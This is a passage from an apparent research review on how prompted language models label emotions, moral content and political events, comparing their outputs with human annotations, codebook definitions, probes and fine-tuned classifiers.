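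The open models were also compressed to four bits per weight. In a check with Llama 3 8B on moral comments, the majority label had a micro F1 of 0.078 at four bits, below all three annotators (0.090, 0.243 and 0.122). With the less compressed eight-bit version, it scored 0.124, about the same as the first and third annotators (0.123 and 0.126) but still below the second (0.208).

In a further comparison, the single best annotator does clearly better than the majority label on two of three metrics for every model except Llama 2 70B. But picking the best of five or six people after seeing the results would favour individuals even if voting did no harm.

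The study is correlational, and each group of annotators had only 71 to 100 test comments. It concludes only that majority voting is one factor, and it still finds a large gap to trained classifiers such as Demux, which also learned from majority labels.

A group of annotators who tend to agree can be a better source of labels than one person. For trained classifiers, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that grouping such annotators worked better than using majority labels or training a separate model for each annotator. The group can be nearly as consistent as one person and supplies far more labels.

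### Learning one annotator's habits

If inconsistency is part of the problem, models should do better with a simple, consistent rule. The annotator who marked "authority" whenever a comment mentioned an authority figure followed such a rule, and, as described earlier, all six models improved on this label. GPT-4o mini's rise in F1 from 0.228 to 0.399 is uncertain, because the score with random labels varied by ±0.188 between runs and the two ranges overlap. On "equality", where the researchers had noticed no such habit, the same model's F1 fell from 0.394 to 0.245.

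The version with written reasoning is more informative. Here the experts' reasoning stated the annotator's habit openly, which reasoning written after the fact often fails to do. The table shows how much F1 on "authority" rose above the score with randomised prompts:

| Model | 45 demonstrations, labels only | 15 demonstrations with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.082 | +0.173 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.161 | +0.195 |
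| Llama 2 70B | +0.018 | +0.150 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.084 | +0.141 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.038 | +0.108 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.171 | −0.009 |

Five of the six models improved more when the reasoning in the demonstrations spelled out the rule, even with only a third as many demonstrations. This suggests that reasoning can help when it includes the actual rule for assigning labels, although the evidence comes from one annotator and one label.

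*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task on disagreement between annotators. Its four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. One of its two tasks was to predict the label a particular person gave.

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, put ten of an annotator's earlier labels in the prompt and made no change to the model. The winning entry, by Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a specially trained 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as many of the annotator's labels as would fit, which was about 16 to 35 on average. They also tried it with just one. The table gives the error in predicting individual labels, where lower is better:

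| Task | Always the most common label | GPT-4o, ten examples | Trained Gemma, one example | Trained Gemma, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.239 | 0.172 | 0.185 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.362 | 0.14 | 0.216 | 0.119 |
| Inference | 0.345 | 0.25 | 0.321 | 0.270 |

Adding the annotator's age, gender and similar details barely helped the trained Gemma model, so the prompt's benefit came from the examples of how that person had labelled other texts.

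Models also picked up individual annotators' habits. On the paraphrase task, which uses a scale from −5 to 5, one annotator gave 0 to most pairs of questions that didn't contradict each other, even unrelated ones. Ignatev and colleagues found that models tended to copy this habit, and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. However, the prompts that worked better for this purpose preserved each annotator's mix of labels, so a model could learn to answer 0 more often without learning when to do so.

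The paraphrase and inference datasets include explanations that annotators wrote for their own labels, so no outsider had to guess at their reasons. With these explanations added, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.14 to 0.13 on paraphrase and from 0.25 to 0.23 on inference. Llama 3.1 70B's error fell slightly on paraphrase but rose from 0.22 to 0.25 on inference. Each development and test set had only 50 items, so differences of this size mean little.

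Irony was much harder. GPT-4o barely beat always guessing the most common label, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than that, perhaps because the texts came in nine languages. Models often predicted that everyone would agree on a text that looked straightforward. One post reminisced about old Indian coins, and someone replied, "How old are you?" Most annotators called the reply ironic, but the models read it literally, even with ten labels from each annotator.

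### Writing labels one after another

Another difficulty, even with consistent demonstrations, is that a language model has to write its labels in sequence. At each step, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and these must add up to 1. That suits a task with one right answer, but in a multilabel task, a comment might be 90 percent likely to express anger and 80 percent likely to express sadness, and no single step can represent both probabilities.

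What the model can do is spread the labels over several steps. The probability of a list of labels y₁, …, yₖ for text x is then

p(y₁, …, yₖ | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with another factor for the decision to stop. Each new label depends on the ones already written.

Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) examined these probabilities in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*. They gave the models ten demonstrations from SemEval, GoEmotions with pooled emotions, the moral comments, or an artificial task about which objects are in which boxes. The larger and more heavily tuned models usually put nearly all the probability on one label at each step. The 8-billion-parameter base model concentrated its probability less, and its top probability on SemEval was most often around 40 percent.

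Suppose a model gives "anger" a probability of 97 percent at the first step and "sadness" 2 percent. After writing "anger", it may give 95 percent to "disgust", which had almost no probability at the first step, even though "sadness" had ranked second. It may then stop without writing "sadness" at all.

When a model wrote another label after its first on SemEval, that label was not the first step's runner-up 48 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the model. On GoEmotions, the range was 22 to 50 percent. The skipped runner-up never appeared later in at least 78 percent of these cases on SemEval and 91 percent on GoEmotions.

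The probabilities don't predict when a model is about to stop either, since they mostly looked the same whether or not another label followed. The first label also tended to be more accurate than the second. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models perform a series of single-label classifications rather than weighing the labels together.

This behaviour was even more pronounced on the boxes task, which has objectively correct answers, so it isn't specific to emotions. The near-certainty therefore doesn't show that a model strongly favours one label for an ambiguous comment. It also makes the first step a poor guide to how people would disagree, which is a problem for anyone who wants a distribution of labels.

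Demonstrations strongly affect how many labels a model gives. When Ma and colleagues varied the share of multilabel examples in a ten-example prompt, the share of multilabel answers roughly followed it, across models and datasets. So these models used the answers in the prompt, or at least their form.

About 84 percent of GoEmotions training comments have exactly one label under the full scheme, so 25 random demonstrations will include about four with more than one. A model that copies this proportion will usually stop after one label. If a researcher picks mostly multilabel examples to illustrate the scheme, the model will tend to add labels that the annotators didn't give. Either choice changes the F1 score without changing what the model has learned about any particular emotion.

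Filling in every answer at once can also make an answer depend on its position in the list. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and can fill them in any order. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, gave such models a list of yes-or-no blanks, one per label. On GoEmotions, the first blank came out positive 99.4 percent of the time because of its position. Asking about each label in a separate prompt removed this effect. On a dataset of news articles, it raised macro F1 from 0.109 to 0.382 and left micro F1 almost unchanged.

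### Information that the answers leave out

If a model's written answers are poor, its internal activity may still contain better ones. Researchers can test for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict human labels from that activity without changing the model. Ma and colleagues trained one probe for each label, using the last layer's activity as the model writes its first label.

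They scored the results with example F1, which is calculated for each text and then averaged:

example F1 = (1/N) Σᵢ 2|Yᵢ ∩ Ŷᵢ| / (|Yᵢ| + |Ŷᵢ|)

As before, Yᵢ is the human label set and Ŷᵢ the predicted one. The test sets had 200 texts each, balanced between texts with no label, one label and several:

| Method | GoEmotions | Moral comments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, direct output | 0.39 | 0.59 |
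| Llama 3 70B, asked about each label separately | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Probe of Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| BERT (Demux) | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The paper lists the same fine-tuning scores for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, so it is unclear which model they belong to. The probe results cover both sizes and are almost identical. On GoEmotions, the smaller model's probe scored 0.57, while the model's direct output scored 0.32.

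The increase from 0.39 to 0.56 shows that the model's internal activity contains information about the human labels that its answers don't use. A low score from prompting therefore doesn't mean the model can't tell these emotions apart. The increase is also evidence against the idea that the prior alone determines how well the model can perform, because the same pretrained model supports a much better classifier.

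But the probe had a large advantage because it learned from a whole training set of human labels, while the prompt had ten examples. The probe could learn the dataset's mapping and how frequent each label was, and it didn't have to write its answers step by step. The comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

Writing labels one after another can't be the main reason for the gap on GoEmotions. Fine-tuned Llama 3 still writes them that way, and it scores slightly higher than the probe. Asking about each label separately, which avoids the sequence without adding training data, raises the score by only 0.04. Writing labels in sequence may lower scores more on the moral comments, because the fine-tuned model scores well below the probe there, but asking about each label separately also lowers the score on those comments.

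Ma and colleagues also trained probes to predict the model's own answers from its activity at the first label, and these were less accurate for later labels. For Llama 3 70B Instruct on GoEmotions, the micro F1 was 0.856 overall but 0.440 for labels after the first, as one would expect if the model had not yet computed the rest of its answer. On SemEval, where tweets often have several labels, the drop was much smaller, from 0.844 to 0.758. Models may therefore compute more of their answer in advance when a task regularly calls for more than one label.

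Iyer and colleagues found a similar gap using only comments with a single label, where sequence can't matter. With all 28 labels listed in the prompt but no demonstrations, the six larger models had macro F1 scores of 0.208 to 0.289, while probes of all seven models reached 0.36 to 0.40. The gap was wider with only four sentiment classes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.351 by answering and 0.642 with a probe, so a model's answers can fall far short of what a trained classifier can extract even when there are few labels.

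Those four classes are positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral, and a model can't infer where this dataset separates "ambiguous" from "neutral" without seeing examples. A probe learns that boundary from thousands of examples. So does BERT, which scored highest in Ma and colleagues' comparison even though it started with no better understanding of emotion than a modern language model.

Prompted models probably fall behind mainly because they get too little evidence about how the dataset maps text to labels, and their priors fill in the rest. Strong priors and contradictory labels make this shortage worse. However, a model with a weak prior would face the same shortage, and its predictions would be guesses.

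## Written definitions that conflict with the model's own concept

A written definition states how a dataset maps text to labels, while demonstrations only imply it. The model may still have its own concept of the label. For example, the comment "you're an idiot" is offensive under a definition of offensive language that includes any insult, but it isn't hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on a group identity, such as race or religion. Many systems would call it toxic, a word that datasets define differently.

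Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, used these differences to test how much a definition can change a model's answers. They ran nine instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, on five main datasets of tweets, game chat, news comments and forum posts. Each model answered yes or no for 1,000 texts per dataset.

### Comparing a model's concept with the dataset's

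The researchers first asked each model to describe the concept in its own words. An encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then processed the model's description and the dataset's definition. The cosine similarity between the two lists is the model's definition-specific familiarity:

familiarity = e(description) · e(definition) / (‖e(description)‖ ‖e(definition)‖)

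Here e is the encoder, and a higher value means the two texts are closer in meaning. The study averaged the result over six encoders. The calculation needs no labelled data, so a researcher could use it to choose a model before annotating anything.

Across nine models and six datasets (the main five plus one more), familiarity correlated with accuracy at +0.74 when the models had only the name of the task. Most of that correlation comes from differences between datasets. The forum dataset, for example, had both the lowest familiarity and the lowest accuracy. The partial correlation, which removes these differences by comparing models only within the same dataset, was +0.41 (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Familiarity therefore accounts for about 17 percent (0.41 squared) of the remaining variation in accuracy.

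Memorising the texts didn't have the same benefit. Casanova and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of a text and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. Three versions of this measure had partial correlations of −0.15 to −0.19 with accuracy.

The partial correlation with familiarity was +0.53 when the prompt included the definition and four examples, no lower than when it included neither. Familiarity should matter less if the definition replaces the model's own concept, so this result suggests that the model's concept still affects its answers. However, the analysis controls for the dataset but not for the model, so the correlation might arise because generally stronger models both describe concepts better and label texts more accurately. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

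### Errors fixed and correct answers broken

A small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. Casanova and colleagues therefore measured two rates against the model's answers without a definition or examples:

rescue rate = P(right with the new prompt | wrong without it)

corruption rate = P(wrong with the new prompt | right without it)

If a is the original accuracy, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × rescue rate − a × corruption rate

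Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts and gets 800 right. Adding a definition to the prompt corrects 70 of the 200 errors but makes 48 of the 800 correct answers wrong. The rescue rate is 35 percent and the corruption rate is 6 percent, but accuracy rises by only 22 texts, or 2.2 percentage points. At 80 percent accuracy there are four correct answers for every error, so the rescue rate has to be more than four times the corruption rate for the definition to improve accuracy.

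In the study's table of results, the correct definition raised average accuracy from 80.3 to 82.0 percent, a gain of 1.7 points, although the paper's text gives 2.2. Four examples raised accuracy to 81.5 percent, and four examples plus the definition raised it to 81.6. Choosing the examples automatically did no better.

The main result is that new prompts corrected only 34.8 percent of errors. But this figure combines results from several kinds of prompt, and five of them used definitions borrowed from other datasets. Those definitions were wrong for this task, so the errors that remained under them are weak evidence about whether correct instructions work.

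The table allows a rough estimate of the rescue and corruption rates for the correct definition alone. That definition changed 11.3 percent of answers, and in a yes-or-no task every changed answer either fixes an error or breaks a correct answer. The net gain was 1.7 points, so about 65 answers in 1,000 must have been fixed and 48 broken. This puts the rescue rate at about 33 percent and the corruption rate at about 6 percent, so pooling doesn't seem to have distorted the headline figure much.

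Errors were therefore over five times as likely to change as correct answers. Some of this difference would appear even if the definition did nothing useful, because models are more often wrong when they are unsure, and unsure answers change easily. Consistent with this explanation, the rescue rate across the pooled prompts was 51.8 percent for errors made with 60 to 70 percent stated confidence and 20.8 percent for errors made with over 90 percent.

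Repeated correction helped even less. In a separate test, the researchers took errors made by six of the models and added examples to the prompt, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. The total share of errors corrected rose from 7.5 percent after the first step to 16.3 percent after the second and 18.7 percent after the third. For the most confident errors, it reached only 8.5 percent. The prompts also showed each model its earlier answers and confidence, which may have encouraged it to repeat them.

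Examples can explain a task better than a definition. On two further datasets, about irony and subjectivity, average accuracy was 65.1 percent with neither definition nor examples, 68.5 percent with a definition, and 78.8 percent with four examples. The examples still corrected only 45 percent of errors.

### What a wrong definition does

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions that belonged to other datasets. In the table, bias shows whether models applied the positive label too rarely (negative) or too often (positive):

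| Definition in the prompt | What it covers | Answers changed | Bias (points) | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech | Hatred or insults based on group identity | 23.1% | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Fox News hate speech | Threats or demeaning language based on identity | 17.5% | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| GameTox toxicity | Harassment, threats and insults between players | 15.4% | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5% |
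| OLID offensive language | Profanity, insults and threats | 10.9% | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | Rude or disrespectful comments | 9.2% | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | Open and veiled hostility, including sarcasm | 13.3% | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5% |

The models applied the label less often when given narrow definitions and more often when given broad ones. On the Fox News comments, accuracy for six of the models ranged from 61.6 percent with the gaming definition to 78.4 percent with the Twitter one.

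The paper also reports that one wrong definition, from the Fox News dataset, beat the correct definitions by 0.6 points. This is probably an artefact, because the Fox News definition is correct for the Fox News comments, so its average as a wrong definition excludes them, and they are among the hardest texts. For six of the models, excluding these comments raises accuracy from 79.6 to 81.5 percent even when the models get no definition.

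Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model follows a definition here, because the study scored every answer against the dataset's own labels. If a model is given the Twitter definition and labels "you're an idiot" as not hateful, it has followed its instructions, but its answer counts as an error in a dataset of offensive language. Some of the corruption under wrong definitions therefore comes from following the prompt. With the Twitter definition, Mistral Small rescued 73.7 percent of its errors and corrupted 21 percent of its correct answers. At its usual accuracy of 78 percent, those rates would fix about 162 answers in 1,000 and break about 164. Nobody relabelled the texts under the borrowed definitions, so it's unclear how many of these changes applied those definitions correctly.

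Average confidence was 87 percent without a definition and stayed between 85 and 91 percent with the wrong ones. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, but they also note that a model may be reporting its confidence given the instructions. Nothing in the prompt identifies the definition as wrong. Either way, high confidence isn't evidence that the definition suits the data.

### Testing whether models read the codebook

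Political scientists have run stricter tests, because their codebooks often give ordinary words technical meanings. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested small open models on codebooks for protests, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. Under the violence codebook, for example, a clash between a crowd and the police generally isn't a "riot", because neither side in a riot can be a state force.

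In one test, the researchers added an arbitrary exception to the codebook, saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both additions are present. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did poorly when they had to get all four combinations (with and without each addition) right.

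The models also ignored real exceptions. Mistral labeled a manifesto sentence about education funding as welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. In one comparison on the violence reports, removing the definitions from a prompt that already lacked other parts of the codebook raised Mistral's score.

Better codebooks can still improve accuracy. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on classifying what one political actor did to another. The codebook distinguishes between stages of the same action. Announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. When the models chose among 15 categories, average macro F1 was 0.457 with only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with the full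 codebook, which includes examples and rules for difficult cases. When they chose only between cooperation and conflict, the full codebook raised the score by only 0.021, presumably because the models needed little beyond the names.

Reversing the order of the entries in the full codebook changed 21.2 percent of answers, even though every definition stayed the same. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.619 to 0.625, so a researcher who checked accuracy alone would have missed the changes.

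He and colleagues also changed the category names used with the short definitions. Neutral names such as "LABEL_1" gave an F1 (weighted by label frequency) of 0.566, while familiar names attached to the wrong definitions gave 0.105. The models could evidently use the definitions much better when no familiar name contradicted them. However, some original names remained elsewhere in the prompts, which could have exaggerated the difference by revealing the answer in the neutral version and contradicting the new definitions in the swapped one.

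### Giving one category another's definition

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in more detail in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, using the same three political datasets as Halterman and Keith. They kept each definition intact but moved it under another category's name. If the definition of a protest appears under "rally", a model that follows the codebook should label a protest "rally". Flipped demonstrations create a similar conflict, but with examples instead of written definitions.

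The main test used Mistral 7B, ten different rearrangements and 1,000 documents per dataset, with no demonstrations:

| Documents | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Political violence reports | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

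On the protest reports, Mistral followed the new definitions slightly less often than the one time in eight expected from random guessing among the codebook's eight categories. On the violence reports, about two thirds of its answers fitted neither the old mapping nor the new one. The new definitions disrupted the old mapping without replacing it, as rotated news topics did in Krishna Kumar's experiment.

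A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better on protest and violence reports but not on manifestos. On a smaller sample of 200 documents and a single rearrangement, it followed the new definitions 24.5 percent of the time on both kinds of report and never on manifestos. It kept the original label 57 percent of the time on protest reports, 45 percent on violence reports and 49.5 percent on manifestos.

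### Fine-tuning on the original labels

To check whether fine-tuning makes a model better at applying a codebook, Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on human labels from each dataset, then repeated the test with reassigned definitions.

Fine-tuning improved ordinary accuracy scores in all six combinations of model and dataset. It also made the models keep the original label more often when the definitions had changed, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The largest increase was Mistral's on the violence reports, where its rate of following the new definitions fell by only 0.2 points. The rate of following the new definitions fell by 3 to 4 points for both models on the protest reports, and rose reliably only for Llama on the manifestos, by 2 points.

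This isn't surprising, since every label in the training data followed the original mapping. Halterman and Keith had raised Mistral's F1 on the same violence dataset from 0.53 to 0.82 by fine-tuning it. A gain like that shows the model has learned to reproduce the human labels, but the model may keep applying the old rules if the researcher later revises the codebook.

### When definitions and examples disagree

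Most practical prompts contain both definitions and demonstrations, so Mishra and colleagues also varied the two independently. They swapped one pair of categories in each dataset: protest and rally, assassination and terrorism, or welfare and environmentalism. The demonstrations were the 8 to 20 training texts most similar to the query. The table gives test-set F1, weighted by label frequency. The first two rows use the original labels as the right answers, and the other three use the swapped ones.

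| Prompt | Protest, Mistral 7B | Protest, Llama 70B | Violence, Mistral 7B | Violence, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original definitions and examples | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Original definitions, swapped examples | 0.515 | 0.566 | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| Swapped definitions, no examples | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.245 | 0.562 |
| Swapped definitions, original examples | 0.221 | 0.279 | 0.370 | 0.392 |
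| Swapped definitions and examples | 0.567 | 0.597 | 0.739 | 0.793 |

Examples with old labels can make a model worse at applying a new definition. On the violence reports, Llama scored 0.562 when given the swapped definitions alone. Adding examples with the old labels lowered the score to 0.392, while adding examples that matched the new definitions raised it to 0.793, almost as high as with the original codebook.

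The scores need careful interpretation because many documents weren't in the swapped categories, so their correct answers didn't change. In the development data, the swap affected about 87 percent of protest reports and 51 percent of violence reports, but only 18 percent of manifesto sentences. A model could therefore score fairly well on the manifestos without accounting for the swap.

A more drastic version avoids this problem by moving every definition to a new name. Mistral's F1 against the new mapping on the three datasets was between 0.021 and 0.025 with original examples, and between 0.485 and 0.704 with matching examples. So even a 7-billion-parameter model can use familiar category names in unfamiliar ways if the prompt includes similar texts with the new labels, though it may be copying those labels more than applying the definitions.

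Definitions did offer some protection against misleading examples. When the prompt included examples with two categories swapped but no codebook, Llama 70B moved 69 percent of the protest reports it had originally put in one of those categories to the other. Adding the original codebook reduced this to 20 percent. For violence reports, the codebook reduced it only from 89 to 79 percent.

The category names caused part of the conflict. When the definitions were swapped but the examples weren't, replacing the names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's score on protest reports from 0.221 to 0.480 and Llama's from 0.279 to 0.454. The same change added only about 0.03 on the violence reports.

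### Stretching a label and replacing its meaning

Casanova and colleagues found that definitions changed the models' answers in predictable directions, while Mishra and colleagues found that models rarely followed them. The two teams asked the models for different things. A narrow definition of toxicity still describes a kind of toxicity, so the model only has to apply the word more strictly. Reassigned definitions require the model to write "rally" for something it would normally label a protest. Mishra and colleagues point out that their test covers a new pairing of names and definitions, not new category boundaries.

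Most likely, a definition can widen or narrow a familiar category but rarely makes a model disregard the label's ordinary meaning. Models used the same definitions better when neutral names replaced the familiar ones, which supports this interpretation. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) also found in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* that definitions helped more on specialised tasks than on general ones, where models often fell back on their own understanding. This is presumably because specialised labels have weaker everyday meanings that interfere less with the definition.

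The elephant test complicates this account, because small models handled an exception for elephants badly even though it narrows a category without giving its name a new meaning. Making a model stricter overall may be easier than making it apply one specific exception. The toxicity results don't show whether a model checks each comment for an attack on someone's identity or has just become less likely to answer "hateful", because either would make it apply the label less often.

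Emotion schemes need both kinds of change. Extending "anger" to include disgust only widens a familiar category, but using "neutral" for unclear comments, as GoEmotions does, is further from the word's usual meaning. If the pattern holds for emotions, a model should follow the broader definition of "anger" more readily than the unusual definition of "neutral". The experiments on toxicity and political texts don't test this directly.

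### Measuring how far a definition moves a model

Like accuracy, a count of changed answers misses shifts in probability that leave the top answer the same. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, proposed a measure that captures such shifts, called the targeted persuasion score:

score = W(p(answer | query), target) − W(p(answer | context, query), target)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total penalty for turning one probability distribution into another by moving probability between answers. The researcher chooses the target distribution and the penalty for each move. The score is positive if the context, here the definition, brings the model's answers closer to the target.

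In the simplest version, the target is a single answer and every other answer is equally wrong, so the score is the increase in the target's probability. Suppose a definition raises the probability of "neutral" for the booze comment from 5 to 40 percent, while "disappointment" remains the most likely answer. The persuasion score is +0.35, although the model's written answer hasn't changed.

Other versions give partial credit for moving closer to the target. On a scale from 0 to 9 with a target of 9, if a model moves from predicting 2 with certainty to predicting 5 with certainty, its distance from the target falls from 7/9 to 4/9, for a score of +1/3. For emotion labels, the distance could depend on similarity in meaning, so that a shift from "joy" to "annoyance" would count as progress towards "anger".

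Nguyen and colleagues tested the measure by giving the model a false statement about a fact, such as a country's official language, and then asking about that fact. They also tested it on choosing between the senses of a word. Some contexts scored high even though the model's top answer didn't follow them. Applying the measure to codebooks would require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full. Small shifts would also be hard to detect in multilabel tasks, because the tuned models that Ma and colleagues examined put nearly all their probability on one label at a time.

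### When the codebook or the reference label is wrong

All of these studies except the persuasion work treat a dataset's labels or definitions as the standard, and either can be faulty. Halterman and Keith checked samples of 24 to 62 of Mistral's answers by hand and judged the human label wrong in 4 to 10 percent of cases. The samples are small, but even a modest share of wrong labels affects the rescue rate. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 reference labels are wrong, and a model with a measured accuracy of 80 percent answers all 50 of those texts correctly. Then a quarter of its 200 recorded errors are correct answers. A better prompt shouldn't "rescue" them, and the model may well be confident about them.

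Casanova and colleagues addressed part of this concern by repeating their analysis on a dataset designed to reduce annotators' bias against identity groups. Rescue rates were still only 25 to 38 percent. This result makes that bias a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining labels were right.

In other cases, the codebook is at fault. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) proposed reading a few documents from each common type of error to find its cause. The model's label may break a clear rule, the human label may contradict the codebook, or the codebook may be vague or inconsistent. Sometimes the people who wrote the codebook never decided the question, and settling it would change the concept itself.

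The political violence data had several of these problems. Human annotators gave different labels to near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, so no model following a consistent rule could match every label. The codebook's entry for assassination requires deliberate targeting, but a clarification also includes cases where someone finds a body with bullet wounds. Its "other" category mostly covers whatever doesn't fit elsewhere.

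Tai and Li rewrote the entries for "other" and "assassination" and tested Llama 3.3 70B on 1,045 new documents. F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, and F1 for "riots" rose from 0.725 to 0.771 even though its entry hadn't changed. Overall scores barely changed. Unclear instructions can therefore cause some errors that look like the effect of a strong prior.

Tai and Li acknowledge that a higher score after rewriting a definition doesn't prove the new definition is better. In a codebook about politicians claiming credit for European Union decisions, a revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 on the targeted category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. Wording that helps only one model may compensate for that model's prior rather than fix a flaw in the codebook.

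Human coders can have the same difficulty with a published codebook. Tai and Li note that the original coders of the credit-claiming data reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (alpha, like kappa, measures agreement corrected for chance). Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders had several rounds of training, and the codebook probably omits some of what they learned. A model given only the codebook also lacks that knowledge and relies on its prior instead.

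*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) argues that gaps in a written definition are easier to miss with language models, because a model labels a strike without asking whether it counts as a protest, as human annotators do. Codebooks differ on what counts. One widely used dataset excludes strikes and online protests and requires at least three participants, while another includes online protests and sets no minimum size.

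In one simulated study, the codebook didn't specify whether violent events count as protests, although violence affected the outcome being studied. The estimates stayed biased no matter how accurate the simulated model was. A statistical correction based on expert labels didn't help, because the experts had used the same incomplete codebook.

They propose testing whether a codebook is complete by having two experts apply it separately, using nothing else. If it is complete, the experts should agree almost perfectly. They limit this test to tasks where each text has one right answer once the definitions are complete, and exclude subjective tasks. Low agreement on emotion labels therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the codebook needs rewriting.

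## What happens to emotion data labelled by language models

People usually label texts to measure something across a whole collection, such as how angry a forum is or whether one group of users sounds sadder than another. Errors that fall equally in both directions largely cancel out when the labels are totalled. A model's prior pushes its labels towards the same emotions on text after text, so the resulting errors add up.

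### Comparing whole distributions

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the full spread of GoEmotions raters' answers instead of the majority label. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B labelled 2,000 comments with no labelled examples in the prompt. Each model answered 40 times per comment, ten times at each of four temperature settings. The model's probability for an emotion was the share of its answers that included that emotion, and the human probability was the share of raters who chose it.

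The study measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ)

Here p is the human distribution over emotions, q is the model's, and m is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no emotion in common. Suppose two raters call the booze comment neutral, one calls it disappointment, and a model answers "disappointment" all 40 times. The divergence is then 0.46, about the average for the best of the four models:

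| Model | Average divergence | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

RoBERTa is a small classifier similar to BERT. The last column shows whether a model's answers varied more on comments that raters disagreed about. The correlation is about 0.2, which is too weak for a researcher to find disputed comments by asking one of these models the same question many times.

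Part of the divergence is sampling noise, because three to five raters are a small sample of readers. Suppose readers split evenly over four emotions, and three raters each pick one. A model that reproduced the four-way split exactly would still have an average divergence of about 0.27 from those three answers. The 2,000 sampled comments were also more disputed than the full dataset. The raters all disagreed with one another on a quarter of them, compared with 6.3 percent of the full dataset.

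Noise is a much weaker explanation for the divergence on comments where every rater chose the same emotion. On those comments, the models' divergence still averaged 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa.

RoBERTa had a large advantage, though, because it was trained on labels from the same pool of raters and could learn their habits along with the emotions. If the 2,000 comments came from the whole dataset, as the description of the sample suggests, it had also seen many of them in training. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires training on the dataset, not a larger model. Their evidence on size is limited, because they tested only two models with 8 billion parameters and two of the smaller commercial ones.

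The researchers ran a similar test on EmoBank, whose raters scored sentences from 1 to 5 for pleasantness, excitement and sense of control. Qwen3-8B again had the lowest average error, but mainly because its scores stayed near the middle of the scale. They had a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people's scores. Such a model looks accurate on each sentence but understates the difference between a happy group and a miserable one.

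### Emotions that models overuse and miss

The table shows how much more or less often each model gave some of the GoEmotions labels than the raters did, in percentage points:

| Emotion | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | +18.2 | +15.6 | +27.0 | +2.0 |
| Annoyance | +9.7 | +10.5 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| Anger | +7.2 | +4.4 | +13.2 | +1.9 |
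| Amusement | +9.7 | +15.3 | +9.0 | +2.1 |
| Neutral | −12.2 | −3.8 | −14.3 | +16.1 |

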